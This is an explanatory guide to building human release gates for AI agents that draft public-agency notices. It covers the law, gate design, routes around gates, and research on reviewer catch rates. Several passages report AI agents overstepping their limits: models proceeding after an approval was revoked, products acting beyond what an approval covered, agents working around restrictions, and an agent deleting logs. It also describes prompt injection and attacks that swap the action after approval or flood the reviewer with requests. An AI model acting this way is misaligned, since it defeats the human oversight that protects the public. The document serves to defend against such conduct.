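An older set of US rules, OMB's 2002 information-quality guidelines, applies more directly to the web page. OMB concluded that agencies should not disseminate substantive information that falls below a basic level of quality. It also told them to develop a process for reviewing quality before dissemination, which may use existing practices, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Agency Data Quality Guidelines Issued*. The guidelines do not count press releases or letters to individuals as dissemination, so they cover only the web page among the five messages. Some agencies have narrowed the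 exemption. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, applies it only to press releases about information it has already released elsewhere.

### Protected information before the draft

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how US agencies handle classified information and "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but still needs protection. In a notice of March 30, ISOO (2026) told agency staff not to enter either kind into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such material. The notice is guidance, but it is based on executive orders and federal regulations that agencies already have to follow.

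The rule covers what goes into the system, so reviewing the output cannot cure a breach. The benefits agent described earlier searches the regulations on the web and runs on a model in a commercial data center. If a federal agency used it, and a claimant's file counted as controlled information, the notice would appear to forbid giving the agent the file. The wording is loose, and an agency might argue that an accredited commercial service is acceptable. ISOO advises agencies to involve their information security and records staff when they assess a system. For the denial letter and the note to the minister, agencies have to consult those staff before deciding who will review the draft.

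### The EU's labeling exemption

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest of these laws to rewarding a release gate. Since August 2, 2026, an organization must disclose that it used AI to generate or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

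The Act does not require human release. An agency can publish an unreviewed notice if it labels the notice as AI-generated. But few agencies will want that label on a page about benefit deadlines, so the exemption for reviewed text gives them a reason to have somebody read the page first.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, which excludes professional correspondence and internal documents. The press release and the web page are covered, because they are published and public services are a matter of public interest, but the appointment reminder, the denial letter and the note to the minister are not. This is almost the reverse of the US approach, in which the denial letter gets the most attention.

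Human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means having the authority to "approve, alter or reject" the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval without real engagement does not count. The agency must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

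The European Commission gives two examples from government. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label it as such unless somebody has reviewed it. A civil protection agency does not have to label an AI-generated safety warning if a public official approved it before publication. An agency in the EU may sometimes want to send an urgent AI-generated warning without waiting for an official, but it must then label the warning.

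The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review. An official might approve the benefits notice, and an agent might then cut the postal deadline to make it fit the page. Under the guidelines, the result counts as AI-generated text that nobody has reviewed. Similarly, the guidelines exempt a machine translation added after approval only if a person has reviewed the translation itself.

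The Act is binding law, and national authorities enforce it in most cases, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. In *Part 1*, a note on the draft version, the law firm William Fry still expects the authorities to follow the guidelines closely. An agency can also sign a voluntary code of practice on labeling to help show that it complies.

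Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight directly, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, which is a legal version of the authority to refuse. The article would probably cover an agent that assessed housing claims, but not one that only worded the letter after a caseworker had decided. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

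### The authority ladder

In a FedScoop commentary on an "authority ladder", Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist who advises organizations on adopting AI, proposes that US agencies sort agents, rather than messages, by level of authority. At the first level, an advisory system reads approved information and proposes text, and a person acts on it. At the second, an agent can take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment, with short-lived credentials, full logs and set points at which it needs approval. The third level covers unreviewed external communication and record changes, as well as decisions with legal or financial consequences. Before allowing this, an agency should have independent testing, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a rehearsed incident plan. The proposal is his own and has no official force.

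The ladder does not separate the five messages very well. An agent with draft-only access stays at the first level whether it is drafting a reminder or a denial letter, so the ladder does not help in deciding who should review what. If the agent can send messages without review, the reminder moves to the third level along with the press release, because both are external communication. That level calls for independent testing and a rehearsed incident plan, which seem excessive for a text message about an appointment.

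The web page could belong on the second level, because the agency can restore the old page, or on the third, because the agent is communicating with the public. The note to the minister is the hardest to classify. It stays within the government, the agent changes no record, and the minister makes the decision, so an agent that sent the note directly might count as a second-level system. However, the minister could sign an order based on that note.

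The commentary's other proposal, an "authority statement" for every agent, is more useful here. The statement would list the agent's credentials, the data it can read, its ability to communicate externally and the actions it can take without human approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority. The benefits office could put the results of the five questions into such a statement. The only action listed as not needing approval would be sending appointment reminders from the approved template, and anyone who later wanted to add web page corrections would have to ask for approval.

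## Building the gate

Once the benefits office has decided which messages need a person's release, it must make sure they cannot go out without it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. A release gate meets the first condition by denying the agent access to the approval page and the publishing credential. It meets the second by tying each release to one fixed version of the message.

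### The path of a notice

The agent writes its notice to a draft store, a folder or database with no connection to any official channel. Its own account lets it read the decision memo and the current web page and add drafts, but not change a draft after submitting it. A correction becomes a new draft with a new number. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys. A separate identity also lets the office shut the agent off without locking out an employee. The Government of Canada advises departments to keep the off switch outside the agent, and to pause an agent when the employee responsible for it leaves, unless somebody else has taken it over.

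Ordinary software then checks the draft for problems such as a broken link, a date that differs from the memo, hidden text in a file or a number in the format of a claimant's identifier. These checks may send a draft back or flag a line for the reviewer, but they should never be able to release anything.

The office can also have a second language model check the draft, but it needs to show that model the message itself rather than just the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models to approve or refuse a set of actions, some of which an attacker had altered. With only the agent's description, the models refused 30% of the altered actions. With a card that separate software had generated from the action, they refused 98%. In one case, the action was an email that sent a report to the user's boss, with a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the agent's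 description, which left out the blind copy, and all 15 refused the card. With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless actions, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The experiment tested for tampering, so it didn't measure how often a model would notice a wrong deadline.

If the draft passes the checks, it joins the reviewer's queue. The reviewer signs in with their own account, on a page that the agent cannot open. The page should show the full message and its destination, and either leave out the agent's summary or clearly mark it.

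A separate login offers little protection if an agent can operate the reviewer's browser. The office can require a passkey, a credential on a phone or security key that the reviewer must unlock for each release. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, approving on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over approving on a trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer, but none of the simulated attacks took over that computer's display. Reviewers can probably use their ordinary work computers as long as no agent runs on them.

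A publishing service sends the approved version. It is a small, ordinary program with no language model, and it holds the credentials for the website and outgoing mail. The agent cannot call it. The approval page passes it an approval number, and the service looks up the matching message. It accepts no text, addresses or instructions from anywhere else.

The service has to check the approval again just before publishing, because a reviewer may have withdrawn it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested how five language models behave when an approval is revoked mid-task. The models had the rule, but if nobody notified them of the change, they mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. In a set of programming tasks, a publishing system that checked only whether the files had changed let through all 12 revoked releases from three of the models,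 while one that also checked the approval let through none.

Finally, the draft store, the checking software, the approval page and the publishing service each record their actions in a log that the agent cannot write to. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger of giving an agent write access to logs, using the example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

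The log should record the draft number, the check results, the reviewer, the time, the destination and the outcome, so that an investigator can reconstruct the release. The log doesn't need a second copy of every denial letter. The Canadian guide advises departments to log the actual values an agent passes to a tool only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it.

### What an approval has to cover

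A reviewer's approval should cover the message's exact text, attachments, recipients, channel and sending time, because a change in any of them can make a correct message wrong. Approval of "the April notice" does not identify which version the reviewer approved.

The text sent has to match the text the reviewer checked, word for word. An editor might tidy "You may renew by post until April 24" into "you must renew by post by April 24" without noticing that the new version rules out other ways to renew. Attachments matter too, because many people skip the letter and go straight to the form.

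A group address can gain members between approval and sending, so the approval should cover only the list of recipients the reviewer saw. The channel also affects the meaning. A text message may cut off the part of a notice that gives the postal deadline, and an answer to one claimant's question could mislead everyone else if it appeared on the website. Approvals also need an expiry date, because "the deadline is next Friday" is true for only one week, and a notice approved in March could otherwise go out in May.

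European payment law has a similar rule, known as dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorizes a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the bank must show both to the payer. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

Some AI products have failed to tie an approval to the action it covers. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories about three agent products, whose makers have since fixed the flaws. In 12 of them, a product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

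When a message needs several approvals, they must all apply to the same version. Suppose the subject expert approves version 7 of a press release. The press office then rewrites the quotation, creating version 8, which the quoted official approves. Neither version has both approvals, but software that only counts approvals would release the message anyway. Santos-Grueiro calls a similar mistake "evidence pooling". The publishing service can avoid this by requiring every approval to carry the same version number.

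### Fingerprinting the approved version

The gate can check whether a message has changed since its approval by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character fingerprint whether the file is a text message or a video. The same contents always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a different one.

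The gate stores the fingerprint at approval and computes it again at publication:

```
when the reviewer opens the draft:
    package = copy(text, files, recipients, channel, send_time)
    show package to the reviewer
when the reviewer approves:
    save SHA256(package), reviewer, expiry time
when the send time comes:
    current = copy(text, files, recipients, channel, send_time)
    if approval is used, withdrawn or expired: stop
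    if SHA256(current) is not the saved fingerprint: stop, alert reviewer
    mark approval as used
    publish current, then log the result
```

The software makes the first copy when the reviewer opens the draft. If it waited until the reviewer clicked "approve", someone could change the draft while they were reading, and the fingerprint would cover words they never saw. For the same reason, the service publishes the copy it has just checked and doesn't fetch the files again.

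The gate marks the approval as used before it publishes the notice. If the system crashes between those two steps, the notice does not go out and somebody has to investigate, which is usually better than emailing 4,000 people twice. The software must also assemble the parts of a message in the same order and format each time, or identical messages would have different fingerprints.

A fingerprint reveals a change but does not prevent one. If the agent could write to the approval records, it could replace both the message and the saved fingerprint, so only the approval page should have write access to those records.

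The log can use fingerprints too. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full access to the log could hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, so Kodathala and colleagues add a secret key to the calculation.

### When a linked PDF changes after approval

Suppose the new deadline notice links to a renewal form in PDF. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the reviewer reads the notice and the form, sees April 30 in both, and approves them for publication at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The approval page saves a fingerprint that begins 4f9a.

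On Tuesday afternoon a colleague in the forms team notices an old telephone number in the PDF. The colleague makes the correction in last year's template, which gives the deadline as March 31, and uploads the new file to the same web address. The colleague doesn't tell the reviewer because they think only the telephone number has changed.

If the fingerprint covers only the text of the page, the fingerprints will match because the text still contains the same link, and the notice will go out. The page will then give the date as April 30, while the form gives March 31. A claimant who opens the form in April may conclude that they are too late.

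If the fingerprint covers the contents of the PDF, the service computes a different one on Wednesday morning, perhaps b207, and stops. It alerts the reviewer, who compares the two versions of the form, finds the wrong date and asks the forms team to correct it. The reviewer then approves the notice again with the corrected form. Meanwhile, the old page stays up with its own wrong deadline, so the alert has to reach someone at work. The office could also have the service compare fingerprints every hour after approval, which would have revealed the problem on Tuesday afternoon.

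*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) uses the same kind of check for agents that operate a web browser. Software records the recipient and amount that a person approved and compares them with the request the browser is about to send. If they differ, the software cancels the action and asks the person again.

Kodathala and colleagues' system carries out only the version it stored at approval. In the benefits office, the service would publish Tuesday morning's PDF, with the right deadline and the old telephone number. This is safer than publishing an unread file, but it blocks corrections made after approval, so the service should alert the reviewer when a newer version exists.

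Neither method helps if somebody replaces the PDF after the notice has gone out. To prevent this, the office needs to give each approved file its own address and stop anyone from overwriting it. It can't do this for files on another organization's website, so the reviewer has to decide whether the notice needs to link to them at all.

### Routes around the gate

An agent without a publishing credential can still reach people through features that the office doesn't think of as publishing. Most of these features are harmless when an employee uses them.

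An agent that inherits an employee's permissions can do everything the employee can, including things the employee has forgotten about. A separate account with only the permissions the task requires avoids this. With email, the available permissions may be too broad. Google's list of Gmail permissions has none that covers only drafts, and the one for managing drafts also allows sending. An office that uses Gmail therefore has to keep the agent's drafts outside the mailbox. Microsoft separates the two permissions. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a page in an independent guide to Microsoft's permissions, explains that an app can create and edit messages in a shared mailbox without being able to send them. But the app could also edit a draft after a reviewer has read it, so the office still needs the fingerprint.

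An agent with calendar access can also send text through meeting invitations. When an app creates an event with attendees, the server emails them invitations, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. An agent scheduling a meeting about the new deadline could describe the deadline in an invitation sent to 40 housing advisers. The agent should put proposed meetings in the draft store or use a calendar that accepts only internal attendees.

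Shared documents have no separate publishing step, so if the office shares a folder with a tenants' group, the group can read a sentence as soon as the agent types it. Tagging someone in a comment may also send them an email. Drafts belong in an internal folder whose sharing settings the agent cannot change.

Automatic replies are easy to miss because they fall under mailbox settings. *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite*, from the same independent guide, says the permission to change those settings "does not include permission to send mail". But the permission does let an app write the automatic reply, which the mail server then sends to everyone who contacts the office. The office should withhold this permission from the agent and treat the reply as a template that a person approves.

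A scheduled post goes out at its set time, often without another check. If the agent can edit a post after a reviewer has scheduled it, the edit goes out too. So the publishing service should control the timing, and the agent should have no access to the website's own scheduler.

Files waiting for a scheduled release can also leak early. This happened in November 2025, with no AI involved, to the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes economic forecasts alongside the government's budget. The OBR had uploaded its forecast in advance to its website, which ran on the publishing system WordPress. WordPress hides scheduled content from anyone who hasn't signed in, but a plug-in had created a direct link to the document that bypassed the sign-in, The Stack reports. The link followed the same pattern as in previous years. People guessed it 44 times between 11:35 and 12:07 on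 budget day, according to the BBC, and the OBR's staff had not known the plug-in worked this way.

The OBR found no hostile cyber activity. Its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both the government's central website, GOV.UK, and the OBR's own site. For an office with a release gate, the remedy is to keep unreleased files on a system that neither the public web server nor website plug-ins can reach, and to copy them to the server only at the time of release.

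Workflow rules are harder to find because they usually belong to some other system. A case-management system might email a claimant whenever somebody saves a note in the claimant's file, or a website might post any document whose status changes to "final". Saving a draft under such a rule publishes it. The office should store drafts where no such rules run, and ask the owners of connected systems to tell it before they add any.

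### Canada's ticket closures

In the Government of Canada's hypothetical case, a draft-only service agent triggers a workflow rule of this kind. During a surge in requests, its replies cause the ticketing system to close tickets too early, and employees have to reopen them. The agent uses only actions that the office has allowed.

In the guide's second version, the better-prepared team has set the agent to pause and alert them if it tries anything that looks like a closure or starts a closure workflow. Employees have a one-click stop button and have already tested a simple way to reopen tickets. When the agent triggers closures again, the team finds the affected cases in the activity log and reopens them, and every client gets complete service.

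The guide treats this as a success, and the recovery was good. But it worked because the department could reopen its own tickets. If the rule had emailed each client to say that their case was closed, the department could not have taken those emails back.

If the agent wrote its reply in a separate draft store, the ticketing system would not close the case before a person had read the reply. The publishing service would copy the reply into the ticket only after an employee had released it. The system might then close the case, so the approval page would need to show the employee that releasing the reply closes the ticket. Another option is to change the rule so that only an employee's account can close a ticket.

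### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its powers on their behalf. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts it as a "nearly true story". Customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to collect usage statistics. Customers could also name a file where it would save debugging information.

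One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost. The customer was using a permission that belonged to the compiler.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's solution was a "capability", a token that identifies one file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use one token to save its statistics and another, supplied by the customer, to save the customer's output.

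The six cyber security agencies give a modern example in which an organization deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and communicate with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and so gains the agent's powers to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the organization is slow to notice.

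An agency's publishing agent could be misused in the same way, for example through prompt injection. A member of the public who submits a comment can't edit the agency's website, but an agent that reads the comment and holds the website credential can. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that developers should try to reduce the risk and impact, since they cannot remove the flaw. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

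The release gate reduces the impact by giving the agent no publishing power to misuse. The approval number works much like Hardy's capability, because it identifies one message and lets the service send only that one. The publishing service could itself become a confused deputy if it took instructions from the drafts, for instance by adding any recipient a draft mentioned.

An office can also divide the work so that the agent that reads public comments has no access to claimants' files. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer at the security company Fortinet Federal, recommended splitting tasks among agents with narrow privileges and placing the controls outside the model (MeriTalk, 2026). Agents sometimes work around restrictions, so those controls should be in systems that the agents cannot change.

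### Cost, speed and strength compared with a confirmation prompt

| | Confirmation prompt | Release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Often a built-in feature of the agent's software | Separate accounts, a draft store, an approval page, a publishing service and a log |
| Waiting time | Seconds, if the person running the agent is at the screen | Until the reviewer is free, and again if the message changes |
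| Who can publish | The agent | The publishing service |
| Message changes after approval | Depends on the product | The service stops and alerts the reviewer |
| Record of the approval | Usually an entry in the agent's own software | An entry in a log that the agent cannot alter |

A gate requires a modest amount of software. Kodathala and colleagues built theirs in about 5,600 lines of code, plus 610 for the approval page, and have made it public. An agency would still have to connect it to its website and mail system, get it through a security review and maintain it. The agency could also adapt another developer's design. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest of those the researchers tested, and it already ties each approval to a fingerprint of the action and lets each approval be used only once.

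The extra checks take almost no time. The researchers' gateway needed about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify an approval, not counting network delays. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people. Someone who gets a confirmation prompt is already at the screen, but the reviewer of a benefits notice may be in meetings until three o'clock.

How much protection an approval prompt gives depends heavily on the product. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building or running agents. Of the eight approval features they could test, three prevented the action from changing after approval, one did so only partly, and four allowed it. None of the ten packages produced a signed record that an outsider could check. These results reflect default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The researchers did not test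 commercial coding agents such as Claude Code or Cursor.

In simulated attacks, swapping the action after approval succeeded every time when approvals were not tied to the content, and never against the researchers' own system. Their system did much worse when the agent sent many requests to get one through. Even with limits on the number of requests, the simulated reviewer approved a harmful one in 45% to 60% of trials. These percentages are rough because the researchers had to assume how often a person would make a mistake, but an office should still cap the number of drafts an agent can have waiting.

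A small office can have a basic gate without building any of this software. If the agent writes only a few notices a month, it can save them in an internal folder, and the reviewer can paste the approved text into the website. The agent still has no way to publish. Without the automatic comparison of fingerprints, the reviewer has to check the live page and open the linked PDF after posting the notice.

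## Reviewing a draft, and how often reviewers miss errors

With a release gate, a person decides whether a notice goes out. How much this protects the public depends on what that person does before clicking "release" and on the share of faulty drafts they stop, called the catch rate. The catch rate varies greatly with the kind of error. In one large experiment, people caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors they had to apply a set of rules to recognize.

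### Five steps and a faulty email

Suppose the agent at the benefits office has drafted this email about the new deadline:

> To: Housing contacts (6,300 recipients)
>
> Subject: More time to renew your housing allowance
>
> You now have until Thursday, April 30, 2027, to renew your housing allowance. The old deadline was March 31. Please fill in the renewal form or call us on 555-0142. If you renew late, your payments will stop for three months.

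The email is clear and has no spelling mistakes, and its April 30 date matches the decision memo. But it has six faults. A reviewer who takes the following steps in order has a good chance of finding them all.

1. Confirm the purpose and the recipients. The memo concerns the 4,000 people who receive the allowance, but the mailing list has 6,300 names because it includes everyone who ever asked about housing. This step comes first because there is little point in polishing a message that is about to go to the wrong people.

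2. Trace each factual claim to a source outside the draft. The reviewer finds both deadlines in the memo. The three-month stop in payments is neither there nor in the rules for the allowance. The telephone number isn't in the memo either, and the office's contact list gives a different one. If the agent supplies a reference, the reviewer has to open it, and a summary by another agent does not count as a source.

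3. Compare the draft with the last approved version. Last year's email had a paragraph for people who renew by post, who have an earlier deadline. The new draft has no such paragraph, although the memo sets a postal deadline of April 24.

4. Check the names, dates, numbers and links one at a time. April 30, 2027, is a Friday. The words "renewal form" link to the form for new applicants. Automatic checks might catch the wrong weekday, but they would probably pass the link, because it works.

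5. Release, change or refuse. The reviewer could correct the weekday, the link and the mailing list by hand. The penalty is more worrying, because nobody knows where it came from. The agent may have invented it, or somebody may have hidden it in a file the agent read. The reviewer therefore refuses the draft, records why, and has someone look at the agent's source material before it tries again.

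If the wrong weekday had been the only fault, the reviewer could have corrected it, reread the draft and released it. The order of the steps is based on common sense, though experiments offer some support for individual steps, especially checking claims against outside sources.

### Why fluent text hides errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, summarizes earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Releasing the email with its three-month penalty would be an error of commission, and overlooking the missing postal deadline because the automatic checks did not flag it would be an error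 of omission.

Psychologists noticed the problem in aviation long before language models existed. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. According to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a heavy mental load. Reviewers with long queues also have a heavy mental load.

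Reviewers may miss more errors when a draft is fluent. A colleague who isn't sure of a telephone number might leave a gap or type "check this", and one who has misunderstood the rule for postal renewals will often write a muddled sentence about it. Reviewers can use these signs to decide where to look. A language model, however, writes an invented number in the same smooth prose as a correct one. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a researcher, Maynard, who calls such text a "cognitive Trojan horse" because it bypasses the ways people normally judge information.

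A tidy picture can have a similar effect. In *Is it AI?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), Pascal Van Hentenryck, who specializes in AI at Georgia Tech, said of an annotated map that "you have a tendency to trust it" because a human seems to have made it.

The idea that fluent language increases automation bias is plausible but unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested it.

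*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But a reviewer who believes this can still not know which sentence in a particular email is wrong.

### Whether a good record makes people careless

An agent that drafts well for months may leave its reviewers less able to notice when it fails. Nicolas Spatola tested part of this idea in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), which compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for doing a task, the answer alone, and both together.

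Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people who received direct answers from an AI system tended to rely on it more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The commentary gives no figures for the effect. A drafting agent resembles the direct-answer format because it gives the reviewer a finished email.

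Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Some recruiters had a good AI system, some had a poor one and some had none. Those with the good system became careless and made worse decisions than the others, according to a summary by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

The other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, showing them ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a smaller drop, from 82.3% to 45.5%, for very experienced readers, who still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.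 Every radiologist saw the 10 correct ratings first, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from that early trust.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested early trust directly in a much larger experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start of a task. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to change a habit, and months of good drafts might still do so.

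### Catch rates in recent experiments

The experiment closest to the benefits office involved food stamps, a US program that helps low-income households buy food. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, with an average of about four years' experience. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

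On questions for which the researchers had prepared a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw it got 18.5% right, compared with 38% in the control group. On the few easy questions of these, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, so the suggestions misled caseworkers about rules they would probably have applied correctly on their own.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They spent about as long on each question with a suggestion as without one.

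The chatbots still helped overall. Caseworkers who saw suggestions scored about 70% on average, compared with 49% for the control group, and even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points. Caseworkers also rejected some good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools. The experiment therefore measured how well people judge an answer from memory, without the second step of the review. A reviewer who opens the decision memo should do better, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

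Beck and colleagues did give people the source. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table, the rules for reading it and a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had in fact prepared by hand. The catch rate depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Share that people caught | Similar fault in a benefits notice |
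|---|---|---|
| A misspelled figure, for example with two digits confused | 82% | April 13 instead of April 30 |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | About 77% | The postal deadline given as the online deadline |
| A figure that breaks the rules for the task | 31% | A deadline for people to whom it doesn't apply |

The comparisons in the last column are only analogies. The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task, and the experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few examples. But if the rates carried over, reviewers would release 18 of every 100 drafts that contained a wrong digit and 69 of every 100 that misapplied a rule. Language models rarely misspell words, so the errors left in their drafts may be mostly the kind that people catch least often. This is another reason to have a subject expert review the notice.

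Human review can also work well. In medical notes produced by speech-recognition software, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Speech recognition garbles words that somebody spoke, and such errors may be easier to notice than a plausible invention. The paper warns that omissions can be particularly hard to spot. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

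Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result, and most asked people to make predictions they could not check, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Someone reviewing a notice should have an advantage, because a deadline, for example, is usually in a memo they can check.

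### Evidence on public officials

Few of these experiments tested government employees. Gosciak and colleagues note that the officials who decide food stamp claims have more training in the program than nonprofit caseworkers and deal with fewer other programs. These officials might therefore resist wrong suggestions better. However, the researchers based their questions on errors that government offices had made, so officials evidently find these rules hard too.

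*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that, in a test of AI decision support, cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. These rates are much lower than the error rates among radiologists and caseworkers, but the task was different, and the experiment measured only errors of commission. It did not measure how often cadets missed something that the system left out.

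There is less evidence from ordinary offices. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment with public employees, cautions against relying too much on AI for complex analysis. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says automation bias may develop among civil servants and calls for more research.

Governments have relied on human oversight for years. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required it and argued that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies could therefore make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems and letting them shift the blame to the person in charge of oversight. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its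 form of oversight works before it uses the system.

Green was writing mainly about algorithms that help make decisions, such as scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Checking a notice against a memo is an easier task, but his demand for evidence applies equally to a release gate, because an agency that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch doesn't know how much protection it has.

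### Which aids help

#### Access to sources

Letting people look things up appears to help them catch errors. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people in the United States nine answers that language models had written to general questions. Some answers were accurate, and others contained minor or major falsehoods that the researchers had told the models to include. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran their own searches.

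Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate than the first group did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated the accurate answers higher. This suggests that a reviewer should open the memo rather than rely on excerpts the agent has pasted beside the draft. The evidence is indirect, because participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale and did not decide whether to release anything.

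#### Explanations

An agent can easily add a paragraph explaining its draft, but doing so may do more harm than good. Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong output. Explanations reduce that reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

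For the benefits email, a useful explanation would be "page 2, paragraph 3 of the memo", because the reviewer can check it in seconds. A fluent account of how the agent weighed its sources gives the reviewer more to believe but no way to check it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing word-for-word quotations from policy documents, but were still studying whether this improves accuracy.

#### Highlighted claims

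Review software could color the sentences most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a related idea, in which 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

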